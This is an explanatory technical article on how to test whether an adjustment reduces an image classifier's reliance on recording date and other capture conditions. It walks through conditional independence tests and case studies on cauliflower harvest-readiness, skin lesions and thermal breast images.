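# Checking whether a model adjustment reduces reliance on recording date and other capture conditions

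## What it means for a model to rely on the recording date

Image classifiers learn to sort pictures into categories from examples that people have already sorted. They learn whatever separates the categories in those examples, which can include the day and place a picture was taken, the weather, and the camera. If these conditions correlate with the categories, a model can score well without learning much about the things it should judge. The same is true of models trained on medical scans or sensor readings. People who discover the problem usually change the model and then have to show that the change worked.

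Suppose a drone photographs a cauliflower field on four days in late summer, and a model has to tell which plants are ready to harvest. The later days have more ripe plants and also happen to be sunnier. Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023) worked with pictures of this kind in *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, and expected both ripe plants and sunny weather to be more likely on later dates, although neither causes the other. As an invented example, suppose 10, 30, 70 and 90 percent of the plants are ripe on the four days, each day supplies the same number of pictures, and the first two days are dull and the last two bright. A model that labels a plant ripe whenever the picture is bright is then right 80 percent of the time, both on these pictures and on new ones from the same days, without using any information about the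 plants themselves. If next year's ripeness percentages are the same but the early days are bright and the late ones dull, the same rule is right only 20 percent of the time.

Real data can be more lopsided than this. *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes five networks trained to separate normal from sick patients in heat-camera images of the breast. The networks reached an AUC of 0.940 to 0.990. AUC is the chance that a randomly picked sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly picked healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. But the file names contained the recording dates, and the year alone reached an AUC of 0.974. In the test data, every image from 2012 was normal and every image from 2015 onwards was sick. Only 2013 and 2014 had both, with 21 images between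 them, and even within those two years the year alone reached 0.821. The networks' scores are therefore no evidence that they picked up disease, although this doesn't prove that they picked up traces of the year.

### Terms

The label is the correct answer for an example, such as ripe or unripe. A capture condition is a circumstance of recording, such as date, light, device or site, that the model is not meant to judge. It is confounded with the label when the two are correlated in the data but the condition is not a proper basis for predicting the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways this happens. The condition and the label may have a common cause, which is confounding in the strict sense. Or the way people collected the data may have favoured some combinations of condition and label over others, as when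 a clinic records its healthy volunteers one year and its patients the next. Applied work tends to call both confounding.

A proxy is a measurable feature that carries information about another, as a picture's average brightness does about its date. Reliance is the degree to which a capture condition or its visible traces affect the model's predictions. An adjustment is any change meant to reduce reliance. The base model is the model before the adjustment, and the adjusted model is the model after it.

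### Three sorts of adjustment

Fine-tuning means training the base model further, for instance on data in which bright and dull pictures show ripe plants equally often. It changes some or all of the network's weights, the numbers that determine how a picture becomes a score. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) discusses a variant that retrains only the final layer, the head, on balanced data and leaves the rest of the network, the backbone, unchanged.

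A correction acts on the data instead. It may even out a picture's brightness before the picture reaches the network, or remove the component of the network's internal features that is associated with the date. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, corrected data from photoacoustic scanners, which send laser pulses into tissue and record the ultrasound it emits. Their pipeline filled in the readings of broken sensors, realigned sensors that had responded too early and filtered out ring-shaped noise, among other steps. A correction added in front of a finished network leaves the weights unchanged, but they do change if engineers then train on the corrected images, as Bender and colleagues did.

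The remaining option is to apply a rule to the model's outputs. Kierdorf and Roscher (2023), in *Reliability Scores from Saliency Map Clusters for Improved Image-based Harvest-Readiness Prediction*, reversed the prediction for cauliflowers whose heat maps (pictures of which image regions affected a prediction) fell into a cluster with many wrong predictions. Such a rule doesn't change the weights, so the base and adjusted models contain the same network. Inspecting that network can't reveal a drop in reliance, because any drop has to appear in the final outputs.

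### Why the date is a hard case

An image's recording date is stored as metadata in the file header, where it can go missing or be altered, as Jöchl and Uhl (2025) point out in *Temporal Image Forensics*. An image classifier normally never receives this metadata, so deleting it would not make the model ignore the date. The model can still rely on traces of the date in the image itself, such as lighting and sensor defects. Single pixels of a camera sensor fail at random moments and stay defective. One measurement that Jöchl and Uhl review put the rate at 0.035 defects per month per megapixel, or about eight a year for a 20-megapixel camera. Pictures taken close together in time also tend to share scenery, weather and season, as *Content Bias in Deep Learning Image Age Approximation* (2023) observes. These traces are easy to confuse. When Jöchl and Uhl re-examined a method that supposedly dated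 images by their sensor defects, they found that it used something else, most likely the content of the pictures. An adjustment that blocks one trace may therefore leave the model able to use another.

Drift in the recording device is especially suspect because people can't see it in the data by eye. The clearest measured case involves gas sensors. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) examines a standard collection of recordings of ten gases, made in a wind tunnel over 16 months. The experimenters measured the gases in separate batches, often weeks apart, while the sensors' resting signal slowly drifted. The gas entered the tunnel 20 seconds into each trial, yet a simple classifier identified it with 94.3 percent accuracy from the first tenth of a second. The usual remedy, subtracting the starting value from each recording,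 reduced accuracy to chance at the very start, but accuracy was clearly above chance again at five seconds, well before the gas arrived.

Bender and colleagues argue that the same risk applies to medical scanners. They say that sensor degradation, drift in the probe's membrane, software updates and maintenance could become correlated with the diagnosis, especially when a study enrols its groups one after the other. This risk is plausible, but their experiments did not test it, because they compared devices and not dates. They did find that, even after the corrections, a network could tell two scanners of the same model apart without error (AUC 1.0). Disease classifiers used that difference when scanner and health status were correlated in the training data, and showed no notable bias between scanners when they were not. In Bender and colleagues' terms, the scanner's traces had high detectability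 in both cases, but had utility only when they were linked to the label.

Traces of the recording date can also enter through data that seem legitimate. Kang (2026), in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, studied models that combine photographs of crops with sensor readings such as soil chemistry or greenhouse climate. Many images share one reading, so the reading can identify the session, meaning one farm or greenhouse on one day. On one dataset, a published model using images and sensors had scored 0.9037 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight. A classifier that received only the date and time scored 0.9095 on the same test images. Ordinary testing does not expose this problem because a random split puts images from the same session in both the training and the test data. When Kang kept all images with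 the same sensor series on one side of the split, the date-and-time classifier's score fell from 0.899 to 0.595. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) examines several common statistical checks, including confidence intervals, permutation tests and calibration checks, and finds that none tests whether the label is associated with the source of the sample.

Finally, some of the information in the date is legitimate. Plants grow, so a cauliflower is more likely to be ripe in September than in August. In the invented field above, a flawless model would call 10 percent of the plants ripe on the first day and 90 percent on the last, so its predictions would closely track the date. A correlation between predictions and date is therefore not a sign of a fault by itself, and an adjustment that removed it would make the model worse.

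### What "reliance has fallen" can mean

The claim that an adjustment has reduced reliance may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence. X is the picture, Y is the label, Z is the capture condition and f(X) is the model's output.

One claim is that, once the label is known, the prediction carries less information about the date after the adjustment than it did before. Ideally it carries none, which is conditional independence, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. The scores of ripe plants would then have the same distribution on every date, and so would the scores of unripe plants. This criterion allows for more plants being ripe on later dates. However, a good model might still violate it, because a plant labelled ripe in September may be further along than one labelled ripe in August, and the model might score it higher for that reason.

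Another claim is that the output changes less when an intervention changes only the condition. Ideally the output would not change at all, which Veitch and colleagues call counterfactual invariance and define as f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where X(z) is the picture that would have resulted had the condition been z, with all else fixed. For light, this means comparing pictures of the same plant at the same moment with and without a cloud overhead. Such a comparison is hardly possible for the date itself, because a plant photographed two weeks later has grown for two weeks. In practice an experimenter has to alter a trace of the date, such as brightness.

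The third claim is that the model stays accurate on data where the link between date and label is weaker, absent or reversed. In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) use the term "risk invariance" for the ideal case, in which the model's average error, or risk, stays the same however the capture condition is distributed among the examples with a given label.

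The three are connected under certain assumptions. Veitch and colleagues prove that where the label and the condition both shape the picture, as ripeness and light do, counterfactual invariance implies conditional independence. However, conditional independence does not imply counterfactual invariance. If a change of light swaps the scores of two ripe plants, the ripe plants as a group have the same scores as before, so conditional independence still holds, even though the score of each of the two plants depends on the light.

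Makar and D'Amour prove that conditional independence in turn implies risk invariance. For a condition with two values, dull (0) and bright (1), the overall risk is

R = Σ_y P(y) · [P(Z=0 | y) · R(0,y) + P(Z=1 | y) · R(1,y)]

where R(z,y) is the average error on examples with condition z and label y. A new link between condition and label changes only the weights P(Z | y). Say a model misjudges 5 percent of unripe plants in dull light and 35 percent in bright light. If a fifth of the unripe plants appear in bright pictures, it misjudges 11 percent of them overall; if four fifths do, it misjudges 29 percent. Had the two error rates been equal, the proportions would not have mattered, and conditional independence makes them equal. Equal error rates can also arise in other ways, though, so steady accuracy does not establish conditional independence.

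The assumptions fit some capture conditions better than others. Makar and D'Amour assume that changing the condition would not change the label. This holds for a passing cloud or a worn sensor but not for the date itself, because plants ripen over time. The proofs therefore apply better to traces of a date, such as cloud or sensor wear, than to the date as a whole. They also cover ideal cases and do not establish how much a partial reduction in dependence improves accuracy. In addition, a model can learn how to treat a combination of label and condition only if the data contain it, and some datasets lack certain combinations. In the greenhouse dataset that Kang analysed, 4 of the 25 classes each came from a single date.

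### Storing the date without using it

All three claims are about a network's outputs, not its internal features. A network can store information about the date that has no effect on its predictions. Researchers look for stored information with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict a property from the features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, cautions that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The information may be left over from earlier processing and never used in later steps. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) suggests that general-purpose image networks store a good deal of such information, including traces of the camera model.

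Deng and colleagues studied a case in which the unwanted attribute is a person's sex. They trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, among whom blond men are rare, using a method that minimises error on the worst-performing group. The network reached 86.3 percent accuracy on that group. A probe could still read the person's sex from the network's features with 92.5 percent accuracy, though Deng and colleagues note that this does not show that the network's own head used this information. They then froze the backbone and trained a new head on the original, unbalanced data. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 40.7 percent, about the same as for a network trained without any special method (40.0 percent).

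So the stored information did little or no harm with one head and great damage with another. Bender and colleagues found something similar with scanners. Networks trained on data with no link between scanner and disease still had clear traces of the scanner in their early layers, apparently with little effect on the diagnosis. If the adjusted model will be used as it stands, its outputs are enough to judge whether reliance has fallen, but anyone who plans to reuse its features for a new task also has reason to care about what the network stores.

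## Testing whether predictions depend on the date once the true label is known

Because plants ripen over time, even a perfect model gives later pictures higher scores on average. A fairer check for reliance on date compares scores across dates separately for ripe and unripe plants.

A relevance test is a statistical test of whether a model's predictions depend on a named feature once the true label is known. The feature can be the date itself or a proxy such as brightness. *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2020) gives a causal justification for such tests. They use only the feature's value, the model's prediction and the true label for each test image, not the model's weights, so anyone can run them before and after any adjustment, including a rule applied to the outputs.

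### The causal argument

Reimers and colleagues start by drawing supervised learning as a structural causal model, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A is one of the inputs that determine B. With Z as the feature under test, the diagram has three paths:

- true label → training set → weights → prediction
- true label → features of the new picture that are independent of Z → prediction
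- true label → Z → (?) → prediction

The label comes first because pictures of ripe and unripe plants differ, both in the training set and among new pictures. The last arrow exists only if the network uses Z in its calculation, which is an open question.

To answer it, they use a principle from a 1956 book by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that makes them conditionally independent. Reimers and colleagues apply the principle to any kind of statistical dependence, because correlation measures only linear relationships and neural networks are nonlinear.

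Suppose, then, that Z and the prediction are dependent. The prediction can't have caused Z, because the network computes it only after the picture exists. A common cause could be responsible, but the only one in the diagram is the true label, and one can take away its influence by comparing only pictures with the same label. If Z and the prediction are still dependent, the one remaining explanation is that Z affects the prediction. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to refute, is therefore

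f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

which is the conditional independence criterion from the previous section. If the data refute it, Reimers and colleagues call the feature relevant. The partial confounder test, which researchers have used on models of brain scans, has the same null hypothesis.

The elimination works only if the label is the only common cause, which is doubtful for capture conditions. Ripe plants photographed late in the season may be both larger and in brighter light than ripe plants photographed early. A model that uses only size would then give scores that depend on brightness even among ripe plants, and a test for brightness would be positive. Reimers and colleagues avoid a contradiction by defining the other features in their diagram as those independent of Z, so size does not count as a separate feature if it varies with brightness. The argument then holds, but it shows only that the model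 uses something that carries information about brightness. They also accept that the test can't distinguish a feature from an invertible transformation of it, such as brightness from its logarithm.

In a later paper from the same group, *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) are more careful about the word "cause". They write that the method detects whether the model uses any information contained in a feature, but cannot detect whether changing the feature would change the prediction. This reading seems right.

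The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that not every common cause makes its effects independent of each other. The label "ripe" may be one that does not, because it doesn't specify how ripe a plant is.

### An experiment with a known answer

Reimers and colleagues tested the argument on a task where they could see which feature the network used. They made 10,000 small images, each showing either a box or a cross, with random noise added to every pixel. Seven patterns of three by two pixels occur in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough to tell the two apart. The network had a single filter of the same size, and its output depended only on the part of the image where the filter matched best. It could therefore use only one pattern, which the researchers could identify from the filter's weights. The network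 classified every test image correctly.

They then measured how strongly each of the seven patterns appeared in each image and compared this with the output. All seven patterns look important by r², the share of the variation in the output that a linear function of the pattern's strength accounts for, which was between 0.978 and 1.000. Next, they tested for partial correlation by subtracting the class average from both quantities and correlating what was left. The pattern that matched the filter had a p-value of 0.000 to three decimals. The other six had p-values from 0.384 to 0.980, far above the threshold of 0.05.

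The test works on this easy task because images within a class differ only in their noise, and only the noise in the pixels that the filter matched affects the output. Real capture conditions, such as light and temperature, often vary together within a class, so the test may identify several features as relevant when the model uses only one.

### A permutation test by hand

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. One way to find it is to shuffle the data. Take six pictures of ripe plants, three early and three late, with these scores:

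| Date | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Late | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 |

The late pictures score 0.5 higher on average. If the date made no difference among ripe plants, any three of the six scores would be equally likely to belong to the late pictures. There are 20 ways to choose three scores from six, and only the actual choice gives a difference as large as 0.5. The next largest difference is 0.3, from swapping 0.3 and 0.6. The one-sided p-value, for the hypothesis that late pictures score higher, is therefore 1/20, or 0.05. If a difference in either direction would count, the reverse assignment is just as extreme, so the p-value is 0.1.

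With so few pictures, the p-value cannot fall below 0.05, however strongly the model relies on the date. The Jena group later used a threshold of 0.01. Reaching it in this one-sided version requires at least five early and five late pictures, which give 252 possible assignments and a smallest p-value of about 0.004.

If there are unripe plants as well, the test shuffles the dates separately within each label. Suppose there are also three early and three late unripe plants, again with a difference of 0.5. Only one of the 20 × 20 = 400 joint assignments gives an average difference of 0.5, so p is 0.0025. Shuffling dates across labels would also break the link between date and ripeness, making a flawless model appear to depend on the date.

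The calculation also assumes that the pictures are independent. If the three late pictures show one plant under one passing cloud, and the three early ones show another, there are only two observations, not six, and 0.05 is much too small.

### Three tests used in practice

Scores can depend on the date even when their average is the same on every date, since they might spread more widely on some. Researchers therefore use tests that can detect more than a difference in averages, and Penzel and colleagues chose three. Below, S stands for the score f(X).

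**Nearest-neighbour conditional mutual information.** Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and its conditional form averages this over the labels:

I(S; Z | Y) = Σ_y P(y) Σ_{s,z} p(s,z | y) · log [ p(s,z | y) / ( p(s | y) · p(z | y) ) ]

For continuous quantities, integrals replace the sums. The conditional mutual information is zero exactly when S and Z are independent given Y. Suppose half the pictures of ripe plants are late, and the model gives a high score to 80 percent of the late ones and 20 percent of the early ones. With logarithms to base 2, the information among ripe plants is 0.8 · log(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 · log(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits. It would be one bit if the date completely determined whether the score was high or low.

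With continuous scores the probabilities are unknown. Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, estimates the information by counting neighbours. For each picture i, the method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour when score, date and label all count. It then counts the pictures that lie within this distance on the label alone (k_Y), on score and label (k_SY), and on date and label (k_ZY). The estimate is

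Î = ψ(k) + (1/n) Σ_i [ ψ(k_Y,i) − ψ(k_SY,i) − ψ(k_ZY,i) ]

where n is the number of pictures and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for all but small numbers. Suppose k is 12, and that 100 pictures are close on the label, 20 of them also close in score and 30 also close in date. Under independence one would expect 100 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 pictures close in all respects. There are 12, twice as many, so this picture adds about log 2 to the sum.

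To get a p-value, Runge shuffles one quantity among pictures whose labels are close, recalculates the estimate after each shuffle, and counts how often the new estimate reaches the original value. In Runge's simulations with fewer than 1,000 samples, this produced more accurate p-values than kernel tests that rely on a formula. It takes more computing time because every shuffle requires a new estimate.

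**The conditional Hilbert-Schmidt criterion.** This test compares similarities between pairs of pictures. A kernel turns the distance between two values into a similarity, usually

k(v, v′) = exp( −(v − v′)² / 2σ² )

with σ set to the median distance between values. If pairs of pictures with similar dates also tend to have similar scores, the two are dependent. For pictures that share a label, the statistic is

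HSIC = tr(K H L H) / (m − 1)²

Here m is the number of pictures, K is the table of similarities between their scores, L is the table of similarities between their dates, and H subtracts the averages. In effect, the formula centres K and L, multiplies them cell by cell, and adds up the products.

Fukumizu, Gretton and colleagues (2007), in *Kernel Measures of Conditional Dependence*, introduced the conditional version. It works with covariances between a very large family of functions of the score and a similar family of functions of the date, and removes what the label accounts for:

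Σ_SZ·Y = Σ_SZ − Σ_SY Σ_YY⁻¹ Σ_YZ

The test statistic is the squared size of what remains. Penzel and colleagues shuffled the values within each label 1,000 times to compute the p-value. Because the similarity tables grow with the square of the number of pictures, they ran this test and Runge's on random samples of 1,000 pictures.

**The randomized conditional correlation test.** Strobl, Visweswaran and Zhang (2017), in *Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery*, replaced the large family of functions with a handful of random waves of the form √2 · cos(wv + b), where w and b are random numbers. The test, known as RCoT, uses five waves for the score, five for the date and 25 for the label. A regression on the label waves predicts each score wave and each date wave, and the test keeps only the prediction errors, called residuals. The statistic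 is

T = n · Σ_j Σ_k c_jk²

where c_jk is the covariance between the residuals of score wave j and date wave k. A formula gives the approximate distribution of T under the null hypothesis, so there is no need to shuffle. The test handled a million samples in little over six seconds, while the exact kernel test ran out of memory at 5,000. The formula needs a fair amount of data, though. Runge found it accurate only from about 500 samples with one conditioning variable, and from about 1,000 with eight.

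RCoT can also miss a dependence on date because it averages the covariances over all labels, so opposite effects in different labels can cancel. Strobl and colleagues give an example with three binary variables and consider such cases very rare. They may be less rare when the predictions are a classifier's yes-or-no decisions. Suppose late pictures are sharper, so that the model calls 90 percent of ripe plants ripe on late dates and 70 percent on early ones, but calls only 10 percent of unripe plants ripe on late dates and 30 percent on early ones. If both labels are equally common and half the pictures of each are late, the covariance between date and decision is +0.05 for ripe plants and −0.05 for unripe ones. The average is zero, so RCoT does not detect the dependence. Testing each label separately avoids the problem, and using the model's continuous scores instead of its decisions usually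 helps.

### Why researchers combine several tests

A good test rarely rejects a true null hypothesis and often rejects a false one. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test of conditional independence can do both for all distributions when the conditioning variable is continuous. If a test's false alarm rate is at most 5 percent for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence holds, then its power, the chance that it detects a real dependence, is also at most 5 percent for any dependence, which is no better than rejecting at random 5 percent of the time.

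He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, give an example in which two quantities each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of a third, plus separate noise. The two are strongly correlated, but knowing the third quantity exactly would fully explain the correlation. No one looking at a finite sample would think to check the thirtieth decimal, so any practical test reports a conditional dependence that isn't there. Shah and Peters show that, for any given test, every real conditional dependence has a counterpart like this one, with no conditional dependence, that the test cannot tell apart from it. A test can have power only if its users rule out some of these counterparts in advance, for instance by assuming that scores change smoothly with the conditioning variable.

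Penzel and colleagues cite this theorem as a reason to run three tests and go by the majority. However, Shah and Peters remark that the theorem requires a continuous conditioning variable, so it doesn't cover the experiments by Penzel and colleagues or most other classifiers. If the variable takes only two values, such as ripe and unripe, one can test for ordinary independence within each value and combine the results. A paper by He and colleagues adds that in this case there are tests that have a guaranteed false alarm rate and can detect any fixed dependence given enough data. One such test uses a Hilbert-Schmidt statistic and shuffles the data within each label.

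The theorem does apply when the label is a continuous quantity, such as the number of days until harvest. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, point out that sorting the values into a few bins to avoid this problem changes the hypothesis, because the test then conditions on the bin and not on the original value. A plant two days from harvest and a plant nine days from harvest may share a bin, and the later picture will usually show the riper plant. The test may then find a dependence on date that is due to the difference in ripeness.

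Shah and Peters instead predict the score from the label and the date from the label, using any regression method, and multiply the two residuals for each picture. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the average product is too far from zero. Its false alarm rate is reliable as long as both regressions are accurate enough, which statisticians know how to check. He et al. trace the false alarms of kernel tests to the same source, errors in estimating how each quantity depends on the conditioning variable.

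For ordinary class labels, the reasons for using several tests are more practical. The tests differ in what they can detect, they depend on settings such as σ and k, and some rely on approximations. If three tests each give false alarms 1 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote gives a false alarm about 0.03 percent of the time. But the tests all run on the same pictures, so their errors tend to coincide, and in the worst case the vote gives a false alarm 1.5 percent of the time, more often than a single test. The vote also misses any dependence that only one of the tests can detect.

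### Objects, birds and skin lesions

Reimers and colleagues used RCoT to compare ML-GCN and SRN, two networks that list the objects in everyday photographs. The photographs came from MS COCO, a public collection with 80 object classes. For each class, they tested whether each network's score depended on the object's size or position, and counted a feature as relevant if p was below 0.001.

| Feature of the object | Classes where relevant, ML-GCN | Classes where relevant, SRN |
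|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Top or bottom half | 25 | 32 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |

The developers of ML-GCN had mirrored training images at random, so left and right should hardly matter, and the results are consistent with this. Reimers and colleagues prefer ML-GCN because position was relevant for fewer of its classes. The comparison is fairly sound in one respect, because both networks have the same classes with the same numbers of images, so a shortage of data in some classes should affect both. But the difference between 51 and 54 classes could easily be chance, and the number of relevant classes does not measure how strongly position affects the scores. The shortage does matter for individual classes. Area was found irrelevant for toasters and hairdryers, which appear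 in fewer than 75 images each, against an average of 1,267 for all classes. Reimers and colleagues suggest that the network recognises these objects by their surroundings, but the test may have had too little data.

The same doubt applies to their experiment with two species of sparrow. They tested whether a classifier used the yellow patches near the eyes or the white throat markings, which birdwatchers use to tell the species apart, and found no dependence on the size or colour of either (p between 0.33 and 0.45). But they had only 120 images, well below the number at which Runge found RCoT reliable, so this is weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use the markings.

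*Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, 2021), a skin-lesion study, comes closer to the problem of capture conditions. It examined 23 outputs, one from each of 15 networks and eight class scores from a further ensemble. It used partial correlation, a Hilbert-Schmidt test, and a test of whether a decision tree can predict one quantity from the other, and took the majority result with a threshold of 0.01.

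One feature they tested was the area of the coloured patches visible in some pictures. Most of these pictures came from a study of moles in children, and every picture with a patch showed a benign lesion. A network can therefore learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless, even though the patch isn't part of the lesion. They found that 22 of the 23 outputs depended on the patches. Since no malignant lesion came with a patch, the evidence must come from comparing benign lesions with and without patches. The patient's age was relevant for 20 outputs, sex for four and skin colour for 14. Skin colour mattered for all six networks trained to recognise seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, but for only two of the nine trained to recognise melanoma.

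The result for patches is the most convincing of these, because it is hard to think of anything in a benign lesion, apart from the patient's youth, that would be associated with a coloured patch in the picture. The result for age is harder to interpret. Reimers and colleagues note that a network could estimate age from body hair, for example. But lesions with the same diagnosis may also look different in older patients, and then a network that used only the lesion would fail the test too.

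They also tested four features that should carry little or no useful information, such as the lesion's angle in the picture, to see how often the procedure raises false alarms. They report positive majority votes in only two of 92 cases, although their results table contains a third. Both reported cases concern the picture's position in the archive and may not be false alarms. Pictures from the same source have consecutive numbers, so the position is a proxy for where a picture came from, much as a recording date is.

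The study also shows how a majority vote can miss a dependence that one test detects. The Hilbert-Schmidt test found that 20 of the 23 outputs depended on the number of certain fine structures in the lesion, while partial correlation found four and the decision-tree test none. Reimers and colleagues think that such structures make a lesion harder to classify without indicating a particular diagnosis. A capture condition could likewise make the model less certain on some dates without raising or lowering its scores overall.

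### Following one network through training

Penzel and colleagues repeated the tests on the same network as its weights changed, which is the step that matters most for judging an adjustment. They began with an artificial task in which only two of 100 input numbers mattered. Early in training, the majority vote marked 26 of the inputs as used. The number fell to three, the two that mattered and one other, at about the time the network's accuracy reached that of a simple linear classifier. From the 45th pass through the data, only the two that mattered were marked.

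They then trained a network to tell handwritten threes from eights, and tested 20 features that measured how closely an image resembled an average digit or an average item of clothing. Runge's test marked nearly all of them as used throughout training, while the other two tests marked fewer. Penzel and colleagues regard this as a failure of Runge's test, but the vote among the three tests kept it from deciding the result. The failure may be partly because Runge designed the test for continuous data, and the label has only two values. Averin and colleagues list newer versions for mixtures of continuous and categorical data. Accuracy barely rose after the 70th pass, but the features in use kept changing, so steady accuracy does not show that reliance has stayed the same.

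Finally, they trained two copies of a larger network on more than 33,000 pictures to separate melanomas from harmless moles. One copy started from random weights and the other from weights learned on ordinary photographs. Both ended up using about 60 percent of the 12 features tested, including age, sex, skin colour and coloured patches, and both used the position in the archive. Among the medical features, the pre-trained copy relied more on the border of the lesion, and the other on its fine structures. A second run from random weights gave very similar results. Penzel and colleagues plotted how feature use changed during training but did not test whether the differences between stages were larger than chance would produce. A claim that an adjustment has reduced reliance would need such a test.

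## Cauliflower harvest-readiness before and after an adjustment

Kierdorf and Roscher trained a network to judge from drone pictures whether a cauliflower was ready to harvest, then added a rule that reverses some of its predictions. Penzel and colleagues later ran conditional independence tests on the model with and without the rule. They found that the model's scores depended on the recording date without the rule, but found no significant dependence with it, and concluded that the rule had reduced the bias. Kierdorf and Roscher co-authored this later study, so it was not an outside check.

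### Four flights over one field

A cauliflower's head grows hidden under its leaves, so pickers judge its size by touch. They have about a week to cut it before it is overripe. *GrowliFlower* (Kierdorf, Delaney and colleagues, 2022) provides drone pictures and hand measurements from two fields near Cologne, partly to help researchers automate this job. The harvest-readiness model uses the second field, which the farm planted in one day, on 15 June 2021. The team chose 500 reference plants in five plots there and recorded the head diameter and harvest status of individual plants. On each recording day, a drone flew over the area once, and software merged its photographs into one large picture, called an orthophoto.

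Kierdorf and Roscher cut out pictures of single reference plants from the flights of 23, 25 and 30 August and 3 September. The label was Ready if the plant would be ready for harvest within three days, and Not ready otherwise. They left out plants that had already been harvested. This gave 541 pictures for training, 196 for validation (choosing the settings) and 194 for testing. The three sets contain different plants but come from the same four flights.

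Flipped and rotated copies brought the training set to 6,224 pictures, of which 2,432 were Not ready and 3,792 were Ready. Kierdorf and Roscher copied the Not ready pictures 50 percent more often to even out the classes, so there were probably only about 160 Not ready originals. Flipping or rotating a picture doesn't change its brightness or date, so the copies added no new lighting conditions.

All the plants went into the ground on the same day, so each recording date corresponds to one plant age (69, 71, 76 or 80 days), and the pictures can't separate the effect of age from the effect of that day's light. For example, no picture shows a 69-day-old plant in the light of 3 September. The team also flew only on sunny or overcast days, to avoid shadows from moving clouds. This kept the light fairly even within each flight, so most of the variation in weather is between flights. For questions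 about weather, the 931 pictures therefore amount to little more than four observations. The pictures also show at most 500 plants, so some are of the same plant and are not independent.

In Penzel and colleagues' plots of scores by date, the Not ready plants stop at 30 August, so every test picture from the last flight, on 3 September, shows a Ready plant. A model could label every picture from that flight Ready because of the light alone and make no errors on them.

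### Reversing the predictions in one cluster

The base model is a ResNet18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. It classified 72.41 percent of the test pictures correctly. To find out when it goes wrong, Kierdorf and Roscher made heat maps of the validation and test pictures with a method called Grad-CAM. The network's last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM combines them into

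map = max(0, Σ_k a_k · A_k)

where A_k is the k-th grid and a_k measures how much the score of a chosen class would rise if the values in that grid rose. Taking the maximum with zero removes the places that count against the class.

Each map, enlarged to the size of the picture, has 256 × 256 = 65,536 values. Kierdorf and Roscher reduced these to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of values that vary most from map to map. The 50 numbers keep 95 percent of the variance. They then sorted the validation maps into eight groups by spectral clustering, which links similar maps and divides them where the links are weak. Finally, they counted the wrong predictions in each group.

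In one cluster, about 95 percent of the predictions were wrong, with equal numbers of ready plants called unready and unready plants called ready. The next worst cluster had 30 percent wrong, and the rest had less than 20 percent. The rule swaps the predicted class in any cluster with more than 75 percent errors on the validation set, so it affects only the worst cluster. For a new picture, the method finds the five most similar validation maps and uses them to assign the picture to a cluster. If this is the bad cluster, the method swaps the prediction. The network needs no retraining.

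Swapping a cluster's predictions turns its error rate from r into 1 − r, so it helps whenever more than half of them are wrong. Validation accuracy rose from 76.32 to 90.31 percent, as expected, since Kierdorf and Roscher chose the cluster on those same pictures. Test accuracy rose from 72.41 to 88.14 percent, so the rule also worked on other plants, though less well. The bad cluster contained 80 percent of the test errors, or about 43 out of 54. Correcting those alone would have raised accuracy to about 94 percent. The actual figure was lower, which implies that the rule also made about a dozen correct predictions wrong, or roughly one in five of those it swapped. These are estimates from rounded numbers.

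An error rate of 95 percent is strange for a choice between two classes, because guessing should be right about half the time. Kierdorf and Roscher write that the network finds no distinctive features in these pictures, but that would explain an error rate of only about 50 percent.

The way Grad-CAM works suggests another explanation. It draws a map for one chosen class, and Kierdorf and Roscher don't specify whether they chose the predicted class or the true one. In a ResNet18, the sum in the formula, averaged over the picture, is proportional to the network's raw score for the chosen class, apart from a constant. If they chose the true class, the map would tend to be almost blank when the network gives that class a low score, which is when it is wrong. The blank maps would then form their own cluster, with most of the errors for both ready and unready plants.

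That matches the reported pattern. If it also happened with the test pictures, the rule was using the correct answers, and the gain in accuracy would disappear in a field where those answers aren't known yet. This is only a conjecture. Kierdorf and Roscher say the method is for unseen data, which would require maps for the predicted class.

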